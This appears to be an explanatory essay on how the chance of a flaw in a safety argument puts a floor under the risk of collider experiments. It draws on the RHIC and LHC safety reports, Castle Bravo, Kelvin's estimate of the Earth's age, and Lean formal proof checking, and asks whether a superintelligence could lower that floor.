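# Whether a superintelligence could trust its own argument that a dangerous physics experiment is safe

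## Why can a sound-looking safety argument leave more risk than it calculates?

A particle collider accelerates beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and collides them so that physicists can study what comes out. Twice in recent decades, people have feared that a collider might destroy the Earth. The first was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, around 1999, and the second was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 2008. Both times, physicists responded with safety reports in which they argued from known physics that a disaster was extremely improbable or impossible.

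*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the probability in a safety report holds only if the argument behind it is sound. When that probability is tiny, the chance of a hidden flaw in the argument can be much larger, and most of the real risk then comes from that possible flaw.

Human physicists wrote those reports, and a superintelligence might do better. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) used the word for a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". Such a reasoner might find better theories, check every line of its mathematics and derive the same result in many different ways. That might make the extra risk negligible, or undiscovered physics might leave some risk that no amount of thinking could remove. No published work seems to treat this version of the problem directly, so any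 answer has to be an inference from work on fallible human reasoners.

### The three feared outcomes

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, compares empty space to a substance with several phases, as water can be liquid or ice. If the present phase is not the one with the lowest energy, it is metastable, which means it may last a very long time but can still change, either spontaneously or because something disturbs it violently enough. This change, called vacuum decay, would begin in a small bubble and spread at nearly the speed of light, and apparently no life of any kind could exist in the new phase.

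When Jaffe and colleagues wrote, as Brookhaven was commissioning RHIC, metastability was a speculation that no known law required. It has since gained support. According to *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026), the Standard Model (the accepted theory of particles and their forces) points to a metastable vacuum, because the strength with which the Higgs field interacts with itself turns negative at high energies. But the measurements lie close to the boundary with absolute stability, which remains possible. Most of the uncertainty comes from the top quark's mass, 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, and the strength of the strong nuclear force. Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, expect that a future electron–positron collider could measure the top mass to within a few tens of MeV, more than ten times as precisely. This evidence concerns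 whether the vacuum can decay at all, not whether a collision could trigger the decay.

Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain two types of quark, "up" and "down"; strange matter would also contain "strange" quarks, and some theorists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and convert them into strange matter, growing until it had consumed the whole planet. Jaffe and colleagues list four conditions for this to happen at RHIC: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to be dangerous, a collision must be able to produce such a lump, and the stable form must be negatively charged (a positive strangelet would pose no threat). They give reasons to think each condition is unlikely.

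The remaining fear is that the LHC could make a microscopic black hole. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues explain in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that this is impossible under Einstein's theory of general relativity, because gravity between single particles is far too weak. But in some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity might become strong at the LHC's energies. Physicists expect any black hole made this way to vanish almost at once through Hawking radiation, a quantum process in which black holes lose energy as particles. Ellis and colleagues report a broad consensus that Hawking radiation is real, but say that no experiment has been sensitive enough to find direct evidence of it. The danger would come from a black hole that failed to evaporate, settled inside the Earth and absorbed the matter around it. They argue that this would violate basic principles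 of quantum mechanics, general relativity, or both.

Physicists also offer the cosmic-ray argument against all three fears. Particles from space have been colliding at comparable or higher energies for billions of years without visible disaster.

### From the calculated risk to the total risk

Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the proposition that the report's argument is sound. The one in a billion is then P(X|A), the probability of X given A, or the calculated risk. Anyone who has to decide whether to switch the machine on needs P(X). The argument is either sound or unsound (¬A), and the catastrophe could happen in either case, so the axioms of probability give

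P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

The report leaves out two of these terms. P(¬A) is the argument failure probability, the chance of a flaw serious enough that the argument no longer supports its conclusion. P(X|¬A) is the disaster probability given a flaw, the chance that the experiment causes the catastrophe if the argument is unsound. The two are easy to confuse, but an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, a sign error in a safety proof doesn't make the experiment dangerous.

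Ord and colleagues set both unknown terms at one in a thousand. For P(¬A) they think this rather optimistic, judging by how often journals retract papers; for P(X|¬A) it is simply an illustration. The equation becomes

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did occur, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed, as against a sound argument and a piece of one-in-a-billion bad luck.

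The effect depends on how small the calculated risk is. Here are the totals for several values of it, with both unknown terms kept at one in a thousand:

| Calculated risk | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.000 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.999 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.000001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

When the calculated risk is one in a thousand, correcting for the chance that the argument is flawed makes no noticeable difference. Below one in a million, reducing the calculated risk further barely lowers the total, because the total cannot fall below the flawed-argument floor, P(X|¬A)P(¬A), which is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed multiplied by the probability that it is flawed.

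The bottom row of the table covers a disaster that physicists have declared impossible. Such verdicts are not rare. Jaffe and colleagues described the catastrophe scenarios at RHIC as "firmly excluded", and Ellis and colleagues found that black holes and strangelets at the LHC present "no conceivable danger". In the equation, such a verdict means that P(X|A) = 0, but P(X) can still be above zero because the argument may be wrong.

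Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) were more guarded in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* They claimed safety "beyond reasonable doubt" but conceded that someone can always invent a hypothesis that defeats the argument. As an example of what would have to be true for them to be wrong, they described a strangelet that is stable only up to a mass a little below the Earth's. Every star might then hold a small strange core that astronomers would have trouble noticing, so the survival of the stars would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They thought the fine-tuning in that hypothesis absurdly improbable.

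A careful author can only partly include the chance of a flaw in the report's own risk figure. Ord and colleagues note that an argument can allow for the failure of one of its components, for instance by offering two separate proofs of the same step. It cannot fully allow for its own failure as a whole, because that takes a further argument about the original one, and the further argument may also be flawed. This reasoning does not depend on the author being human, so it applies to a superintelligence too.

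*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) makes this point about how courts should treat lawsuits to stop an experiment. It concludes that a very small calculated probability of disaster is close to meaningless as evidence, because the chance of a wrong assumption, a botched calculation or a bad observation is many times greater.

### Theory, model and calculation

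Risk analysts usually distinguish uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about its parameters. Ord and colleagues find this too crude for safety arguments, because it leaves out failures of the background theory and mistakes that nobody notices. They split A into three conditions:

- T: the theories are adequate.
- M: the model derived from them is adequate.
- C: the calculations are correct.

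An estimate of the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth depends on a theory, a model and a calculation. The theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. The model consists of the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, together with choices about whether to leave out details such as the other planets or the asteroid's internal structure. The calculation uses the theory and model to produce a probability. The standard for theories and models is adequacy rather than truth. A theory is adequate if it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the problem requires. Newtonian mechanics, though strictly false, is adequate for many purposes, but not for predicting the orbits of electrons in an atom.

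The chain rule of probability gives P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C|M,T). Whether someone has done a sum correctly does not depend on whether it was the right sum to do, so Ord and colleagues treat C as independent of the other two conditions and arrive at

P(A) = P(T)P(M|T)P(C).

The errors may not be independent, since a hurried team may both choose a poor model and make an algebra mistake, but this makes little difference. Because the terms multiply, modest doubts add up. If each of the three probabilities is 0.999, P(A) is about 0.997, and P(¬A), the probability that the argument fails, is about 0.003. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz put the strangelet risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of running RHIC, using an argument that Ord and colleagues count as around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a modelling or calculation error,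 P(¬A) would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated figure.

The middle term is P(M|T), the probability that the model is adequate given that the theory is. It cannot be replaced with a free-standing P(M), because a model's adequacy depends on the theory behind it. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at between 20 and 40 million years from its temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody then knew to exist. A geologist who left it out today would have built a bad model on a good theory, but Kelvin's model was inadequate because the physics of his time was. More care with the model would not have corrected his estimate, since he had no way of knowing what was missing.

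Collider safety arguments are unusually prone to this sort of error because colliders are built to explore conditions in which the theories are untested. *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), a blog post from the months before the LHC started, credits Toby Ord with an early form of the objection that most risk estimates assume the known physics that the experiment is supposed to test and extend. The post adds, fairly, that it is unclear what the right kind of estimate would be. Johnson calls this a catch-22 and gives Hawking radiation as an example. CERN once relied on it to show that black holes at the LHC would be harmless, although it was still unconfirmed and the LHC was itself a place where physicists might have confirmed it for the first time.

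### A floor with two factors

The floor is the product of P(¬A) and P(X|¬A), so lowering either one lowers the floor. If both are one in a thousand, the floor is one in a million. Reducing P(X|¬A) to one in a million lowers the floor to one in a billion, and so does making the argument a thousand times more reliable while P(X|¬A) stays at one in a thousand.

P(X|¬A) is the harder of the two to estimate, and Ord and colleagues doubt that anyone has much idea what value to give it. Jaffe and colleagues, however, in effect argued that it was low for RHIC. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, who themselves argued that RHIC was safe, had set out assumptions about strangelets under which the Moon's survival would not be evidence of safety. Others had pointed out that the evidence from stars would not rule out strangelets that decayed before a star could sweep them up. Jaffe and colleagues replied that those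 assumptions, even if true, would not make a dangerous strangelet at RHIC any more likely, so a flaw in the argument for safety was not in itself evidence of danger. They also thought it reasonable to assume that the laws of physics do not break down in bizarre ways in a regime only slightly different from well-explored ones, and warned that no limit on the risk is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics. This is a good reply for RHIC, but it carries less weight for a machine that opens a new range of energies, and it is itself an argument that could be wrong.

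We need at least a rough estimate of P(X|¬A), or the reasoning would rule out every action. Nobody can strictly prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with the catastrophe, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel. Physicists can describe mechanisms, though unlikely ones, by which a collider could cause a catastrophe, and leaving the machine off would avoid them.

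One factor can also rise as the other falls. This point is inferred from the equation; Ord and colleagues do not discuss it, and the figures below are invented. Suppose an argument has a 9 × 10⁻⁴ chance of containing a calculation slip, and that the chance of disaster in such cases is only 10⁻⁴, because the physics is right and the machine is almost certainly safe anyway. The argument also has a 10⁻⁴ chance of resting on an inadequate theory, in which case the chance of disaster is 10⁻². The floor is 9 × 10⁻⁸ plus 10⁻⁶, or about 1.09 × 10⁻⁶. Removing every calculation slip would cut the argument failure probability tenfold but lower the floor by only about 8 per cent, because the remaining flaws are the dangerous ones and P(X|¬A) would rise about ninefold. To lower the floor substantially, a reasoner has to remove the errors most likely to accompany disaster, and a count of errors removed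 will not show whether it has done so.

### Two objections

One might object that doubt cuts both ways. A flawed argument could have overstated the risk as easily as understated it, so why should the estimate go up? Subtracting P(X|A) from both sides of the equation shows exactly when it does:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)].

Allowing for a possible flaw in the argument raises the estimated risk whenever disaster is more likely if the argument is unsound than if it is sound. Ord and colleagues point out that when P(X|A), the probability of disaster given a sound argument, is one in a billion, almost any value of P(X|¬A) will be larger. In their example, a possible flaw could lower the estimate by at most 10⁻¹², if P(X|¬A) were zero, but could raise it by almost 10⁻³. For an event reported as nearly certain, the asymmetry reverses and doubt about the argument lowers the probability.

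*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on the same problem, gives a reason why allowing for a flawed argument should shift an estimate in a particular direction. An argument for an extreme conclusion moves its reader far from their starting estimate, so if the argument fails, the reader should move back towards that estimate. In the essay's example, an election model puts the incumbent's chance of losing at one in a billion. A bug in that model is a reason to move back towards even odds, not to become more confident. A lottery is different because someone who gives a ticket one chance in a billion, among a billion players, is still at their starting estimate. The lottery might be rigged, but it is no more likely to be rigged for that ticket than for any other.

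Nobody starts from even odds that a new collider will destroy the planet, so if the safety argument fails, the estimate moves back towards a much lower probability than in the election example. A physicist might reasonably argue that this probability, P(X|¬A), is very low. But to defend the report's figure with P(¬A) at one in a thousand, the physicist would need a starting probability of around one in a million or lower, and grounds for it that do not depend on the safety argument itself.

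The other objection turns the reasoning on its authors. Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake, as they cheerfully admit. So suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that one should take the report's figure at face value. The estimate is then

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷,

still a hundred times the report's figure. When one averages a very small probability with a larger one, the larger dominates unless its weight is minute. To get back to within a factor of two of the original one in a billion, one would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure that Ord and colleagues are wrong, which is a lot of confidence to have about a dispute over method. The objection does show that their figure of one in a million is itself soft. It gives no support to the figure of one in a billion.

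If a superintelligence had written that report, lowering P(X|A) further would barely reduce the risk. It would have to make the floor, P(X|¬A)P(¬A), a thousand times smaller to reach the report's figure of one in a billion. Faultless mathematics would set P(C) to 1 and leave P(A) = P(T)P(M|T). The rest of the reduction would have to come from better reasons to trust the theory and the model built on it under untested conditions, or from reasons to think the experiment would be harmless even if the theory or model failed.

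## How often have physicists' safety arguments been wrong?

How much a superintelligence would have to improve on human physicists depends on how often physicists' safety arguments fail. Nobody keeps a register of these failures, so anyone estimating P(¬A), the probability that an argument fails, has to use a failure rate from other kinds of work or examine the few physics cases one by one.

### Error rates from other fields

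Ord and colleagues start with how often journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers they have published. In MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles from more than 5,000 journals, the raw retraction rate was 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, or about one paper in 16,000. The researchers who counted the retractions also modelled what the rate would be if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and got between 0.001 and 0.01. If their model is right, at least nine in ten of the papers that should be retracted never are, because too few people read them closely.

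These figures are a poor guide to collider physics. They come from biology and medicine, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may make fewer errors. Misconduct also accounts for a good share of retractions (unintentional error explained 62 per cent of those between 1982 and 2002). And a report on whether a machine will destroy the Earth gets more attention than the average paper. But a journal retracts a paper only when somebody notices a serious flaw, so the retraction rate is a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws in its own field. Physicists can also correct their own safety report without a retraction, as happened with the main RHIC report.

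Ord and colleagues use hospital dosing errors to estimate how often risk analysts miscalculate. Across several studies, staff made errors in a median of about 5 per cent of drug administrations, and between 15 and 40 per cent of those errors were wrong doses. Staff therefore gave the wrong dose 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though they knew that a mistake could kill a patient. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest that they make about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and transcription errors.

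At one mistake per thousand steps, the 30-step strangelet argument of Dar, De Rújula and Heinz would have about a 3 per cent chance of containing an error before anyone checked it. Ord and colleagues use a rate of one per ten thousand, which gives a tenth of that chance. Checking helps, but it can miss even simple mistakes. Johnson recounts how an LHC magnet unit built by Fermilab, an American laboratory, exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked what Fermilab's director called a "very simple balance of forces". Engineers had failed to catch the mistake in four reviews between 1998 and 2002.

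### The strangelet bounds at RHIC

RHIC's operators planned to collide gold nuclei about 2 × 10¹⁰ times a year. The usual cosmic-ray argument for safety was that the Moon had survived similar collisions. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz identified a flaw in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, so any strangelet it made would move at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up in its next collision. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there might be slow enough to survive. The three physicists therefore turned to collisions between two cosmic rays in open space, a small fraction of which are nearly head-on.

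Slow strangelets from those collisions would stay close to where they formed, held by the galaxy's magnetic field, and would end up inside new stars. Each would then convert its star into strange matter, releasing more energy than a supernova. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae per thousand years, and the physicists assumed that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were raising that rate by half. This limits the chance of making a slow strangelet in a single RHIC collision to 10⁻¹⁹, and multiplying by 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year gives the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The inputs are rough, although the physicists tried to err on the side of overstating the danger. For example, nobody had directly measured the number of lead nuclei among cosmic rays of the relevant energy, so they multiplied the number of iron nuclei by a ratio of lead to iron measured at lower energies.

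They then wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this does not follow. The bound shows only that a disaster early in such a run is unlikely. If the true risk were as high as the bound allows, 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, the expected number of disasters in 500 million years would be one, and the chance of destroying the Earth at some point during the run would be about 63 per cent.

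Jaffe and colleagues, who wrote the report for Brookhaven, made a worse mistake of the same kind. In their first version they described the bound from Dar, De Rújula and Heinz as a factor of 10⁸ below what safety required. A risk 10⁸ times the bound would be 0.2 per year, enough to expect the end of the world within five years of running. They had also derived limits of their own from the survival of the Moon, under three sets of assumptions about how collisions produce strangelets. For ten years of running, Kent gives these limits on the probability of catastrophe:

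| Assumptions | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Case I (least cautious) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Case II (most cautious) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Case III | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues said that Cases II and III still left "a comfortable margin of error". The limit in Case II was a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. After Kent criticised the paper, they refined the calculation, which lowered the limit by a factor of ten. They also removed the reassuring descriptions and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

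Kent offers a guess about how four capable physicists came to be comfortable with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That number is so small that it seems to leave room for any amount of error. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC is one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon falls to one, and the Moon survives with probability e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The margin disappears because the factor of 10,000 divides the exponent.

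Kent also made an error, doubling the most cautious limits when he copied them. His paper said that Jaffe and colleagues had revised one in 5,000 to one in 50,000, but the correct figures were one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Johnson (2009) repeated the wrong numbers in *The Black Hole Case* and later queried them. Kent corrected his paper in July 2015, twelve years after he wrote it. The error doesn't affect his argument, but it shows how long a mistake can last even in a paper about other people's mistakes.

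Corrections were also slow. As Kent understands it, the US government authorised the RHIC experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to have them reauthorised. In April 2003 the laboratory's web pages still directed readers to the uncorrected version. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found another gap in its safety case, which had not accounted for the fact that only survivors can examine the evidence.

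### The changing case against black holes

Jaffe and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the gravitational effects of a collision at RHIC, and found them so far short of what a black hole needs that refining the estimate would be pointless. They called an accelerator powerful enough to be dangerous "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. They had assumed, as almost anyone would, that space has three dimensions. Two years later, two groups of theorists showed that if space has extra dimensions, the LHC, which was already under construction, might make black holes. One of the theorists put the possible rate at one per second.

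In a new study commissioned by CERN and published in 2003, physicists accepted that, on the new theories, the LHC would produce black holes, but argued that these would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation and so posed no conceivable risk. The following year William Unruh, who had helped to establish the theory of evaporation, and Ralf Schützhold concluded that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes emit the radiation. Unruh did not think this made the LHC dangerous. He told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate. In the abstract of a 2007 talk he called Hawking's derivation "nonsense", because it uses the theory in regimes where physicists know that it fails, but he called the effect itself "almost certainly right".

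In 2008, Giddings and Mangano argued that the Earth would be safe even if black holes did not evaporate. They based this on how fast the black holes would grow and on the survival of certain dense stars.

Johnson sees this sequence as a series of arguments that CERN offered with complete confidence and then abandoned. He seems too harsh about the last step. Ord and colleagues describe evaporation as still the first layer of the 2008 argument, with the other layers as backups, and Ellis and colleagues still defended Hawking radiation in their own review that year. But Johnson is right that each new layer came only after someone outside the safety study had shown that the previous one might not be enough.

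He also noticed that the wording became more certain as the 2008 conclusion passed up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance". Ellis and colleagues, relying on their work, found no conceivable danger, and the committee that reviewed both documents spoke of excluding "any possibility" of danger from black holes. The later documents appear to have added certainty without any new calculation to justify it. In 2010 John Ellis told *Physics World* that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion", though he thought the community had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate that its arguments were valid. Ellis may well have been right about the conclusion, but Ord and colleagues warn that people who expect a particular answer tend to build models that produce it, and a physicist who is sure of the result has less reason to look for a mistake in the proof.

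### Castle Bravo and the age of the Earth

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the area the Navy had closed off, and one of the crew died.

The lithium in the bomb's fuel was 40 per cent lithium-6 and 60 per cent lithium-7, and the designers' model left out the reactions of lithium-7. Ord and colleagues loosely call the omitted process "decay", but lithium-7 is stable until a fast neutron hits it. Johnson, following Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, says that the struck nucleus gave off two neutrons and became lithium-6, which supplied more neutrons and more fuel. Physicists more often cite a different reaction, in which the neutron splits lithium-7 into helium and tritium,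 and the tritium then serves as fuel. A second bomb in the series, Castle Romeo, yielded 11 megatons, three times the prediction, because its designers had also left out the reactions of lithium-7.

This was a model error. The theory of nuclear reactions was adequate, but the designers applied it to an incomplete list of reactions. Castle Bravo differs from the collider cases because the argument failed and people outside the danger zone were hurt. The flaw concerned the quantity that determined how far the danger reached. This is a reason not to assume that P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster given a flaw in the argument, is always tiny.

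Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is the standard example of a theory error, but his model also had a weakness that his contemporaries could find by reasoning. In 1895, a year before the discovery of radioactivity, Kelvin's former assistant John Perry argued that heat might move through the Earth's interior much more easily than through the rock near the surface, in which case the planet could be far older. The model also left out radioactive heat, which nobody could have included at the time. Once physicists had shown that radioactive decay produces heat, they updated the models quickly.

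### A human starting point

Nobody who repaired a collider safety argument found that the collider was dangerous. The 1999 claim about black holes may be true, since nobody has shown that extra dimensions exist. Kent attacked the bounds, and a bound is the largest risk that the evidence fails to rule out, not an estimate of the risk. The Moon's survival may not rule out a risk of one in 100,000, but that gives no reason to think the risk is anywhere near that high. Kent says the real risk is exactly zero if present theory is correct. In their revised version, Jaffe and colleagues stressed that their theoretical arguments were sufficient without the bounds. Kent objects that this was not their original argument, but he did not examine the theoretical arguments.

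Physicists have also written safety arguments that needed no later correction. At Los Alamos in the 1940s, Konopinski and two colleagues examined whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it was unreasonable to expect this. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that a reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed, and urged further work. Hans Bethe, a central figure in the bomb project, still regarded their analysis as definitive in 2000.

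However, the conclusions that have survived are weaker evidence than they look, because there are only a handful of them and some are hard to test by waiting. In August 2008 Ellis told colleagues at CERN that within a few weeks of starting the LHC they would know that the safety group had been right. Johnson points out that this cannot be true for black holes. Giddings and Mangano had themselves calculated that in one version of extra dimensions a stable black hole would take at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth. One would therefore expect to see no disaster within a few weeks, or even a few decades, whether or not they were right about the rest.

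Between 1999 and 2003, physicists gave four main assurances about colliders: two strangelet bounds, the claim that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole, and the argument that any black hole would evaporate. All four needed correction or extra support within about five years. Counting all four as failures would overstate P(¬A), because a flaw counts only if the argument no longer supports its conclusion. Kent's first complaint against Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, for instance, was about how they interpreted their bound and didn't depend on the bound being wrong. The clearest failure is the claim about foreseeable accelerators, which lasted two years. One clear failure in four cases is far too little evidence to estimate a rate, and the sample may be skewed because critics tend to write about arguments that went wrong. But if each argument had only a one in a thousand chance of a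 serious flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw in four arguments would be about 0.4 per cent.

A fair starting estimate of P(¬A) for a new argument of this kind is perhaps between one in a hundred and one in ten. After years of hostile checking it might fall to one in a thousand, and Ord and colleagues think it would be very bold to go much lower for the LHC. These ranges are judgements from thin evidence. With P(X|¬A) held at one in a thousand, the flawed-argument floor for a new argument would be between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. That is probably too high, because most of the flaws in the collider arguments were fairly harmless. Misreading a bound does not make strangelets any more likely, so if P(¬A) includes such mistakes, P(X|¬A) should be smaller.

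### What a better reasoner could have caught

Some of these errors could have been found without new evidence. Kent saw what was wrong with "500 million years" from the published numbers and elementary probability, and told the authors so in January 2000. A careful machine could have done the same before publication, and could have checked Kent's figures against their source. It could also have found the error in the balance of forces in the LHC magnet, the hole that Dar, De Rújula and Heinz found in the argument from the Moon, and the one that Tegmark and Bostrom found five years into RHIC's operation. The two holes are the more interesting cases, because the relevant facts were already available but nobody had thought of the objections.

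The black-hole claim of 1999 is a mixed case. Theorists overturned it in 2001 by calculation, and physicists had been discussing extra dimensions for years, so a more thorough reasoner could probably have reached the result in 1999. It could at least have listed three-dimensional space among its assumptions and asked what would follow if that were false. But it could not have found out by reasoning alone whether extra dimensions exist. The same seems to hold for Hawking radiation. A superintelligence might replace Hawking's derivation with one that does not use the theory where it fails, but that one would still depend on untested physics.

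At Los Alamos, a better reasoner might have calculated how lithium-7 responds to fast neutrons. If it could not, it could have noticed that 60 per cent of the lithium played no part in the model and asked for a measurement before the test, which would have cost far less than the bomb. In that case, greater intelligence would have helped by identifying what to measure, but only if someone then measured it.

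Better reasoning would have helped least in Kelvin's case. A sharper reasoner in 1890 might have anticipated Perry and called the Earth's age much less certain. But nobody then had any reason to think of radioactivity, so the reasoner could not have listed the absence of radioactive heat among its assumptions, as it could have listed three-dimensional space a century later. At most, it could have written that the estimate assumed no unknown source of heat, and it would then have had to say how likely such a source was.

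## How much error can formal proof checking remove?

Computers can already do more to prevent faulty mathematics than any other kind of failure in a safety argument. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof, provided that people write the definitions and proof precisely enough. If a superintelligence wrote its safety argument in a proof assistant, the probability that the calculations are correct, P(C), might come very close to 1. Errors could still remain in the parts of the argument that are not mathematics, and the checker itself could be faulty.

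### What the kernel checks

Most AI systems for mathematics use a proof assistant called Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

To prove a theorem in Lean, a user defines the objects it concerns, writes the theorem as a formal statement and supplies a proof. Lean treats every statement as a type, which is something like a set, and every proof of the statement as a member of that type. For example, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If a user applies that function to a proof of something other than P, the types don't match and Lean rejects the step. Lean checks a long proof by making many small comparisons like this.

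The kernel is the small part of Lean that makes these comparisons and determines whether a proof is accepted. The rest of the system can be unreliable without letting a false theorem through. Mathematicians rarely write out a full formal proof by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that search for the next step, or they ask an AI model. Either can make mistakes, but the finished proof still has to pass the kernel. The idea is about fifty years old. According to *50 years of proof assistants*, the designers of the 1970s system Edinburgh LCF made sure that the only way to create a theorem was to apply a rule of inference to axioms or existing theorems.

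Other programmers can write their own kernels and check the same proof with them. Lean's developers list several, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug.

If the proof checker's kernel works properly, an accepted proof means that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms. The kernel cannot test whether the definitions match anything in the world.

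### An error in a standard physics result

*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) shows that a standard theorem in particle physics is false. Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published the theorem in 2006. It concerns the two Higgs doublet model, a popular extension of the Standard Model that adds a second Higgs field. The model's potential gives the energy for every combination of values of the two fields. If the potential has no lower limit, the fields can always fall to a lower energy and there is no stable vacuum. The theorem was meant to identify the versions of the model whose potential has a lower limit.

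The potential can be rewritten in terms of a size, K₀ > 0, and a direction k, which is a vector of three numbers with length at most 1:

V = K₀J₂(k) + K₀²J₄(k).

J₂ and J₄ depend on the direction k and on the model's parameters. The 2006 paper claimed that V has a lower limit exactly when, for every direction k, either J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

The claim looks right because V has a lowest value in every direction, but there are infinitely many directions, and their lowest values may have no common lower bound. Where J₄ is positive, the squared term dominates as K₀ grows, so V cannot keep falling. Where J₄ is zero, V cannot fall as long as J₂ is not negative. When J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest value is −J₂²/(4J₄), which goes to minus infinity if J₄ shrinks towards zero faster than J₂² does.

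Tooby-Smith's counterexample is a choice of parameters for which J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². It satisfies the condition because J₄ is zero only where k₁ = 1, and there the limit on the vector's length forces k₂, and so J₂, to be zero. In nearby directions, with k₁ = cos t and k₂ = −sin t for a small angle t, the lowest value of V is about −1/t². It is about −100 at t = 0.1 and about −10,000 at t = 0.01, and it falls without limit as t approaches zero. Tooby-Smith proved the same result in Lean with explicit values of the two fields. A correct condition has to include a single number that works for all directions.

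Every potential with a lower limit satisfies the 2006 condition, but so do some potentials without one. A physicist who relied on it could therefore mistake an unstable potential for a stable one, but never the reverse. In a safety argument, that would be the dangerous mistake. The practical damage is probably small, because the error affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists consider only the quartic part of the potential, for which the 2006 conclusions still hold. Tooby-Smith does not expect a large effect on later results. He thanks the original authors for helpful discussions but does not report whether they accept the correction.

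The error had gone unnoticed in a widely cited paper for twenty years. Tooby-Smith chose the paper because he expected it to be easy to formalize and unlikely to contain a mistake. It was one of the first research papers in physics that anyone had tried to formalize, and he believes it is the first in which formalization has revealed a serious error. He calls it a "worrying extrapolation" that many more physics papers may contain such errors. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, and other formalization attempts have confirmed the original result. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem of his own that he had "some small lingering doubts" about. Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections.

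### Machine-written mathematics in 2026

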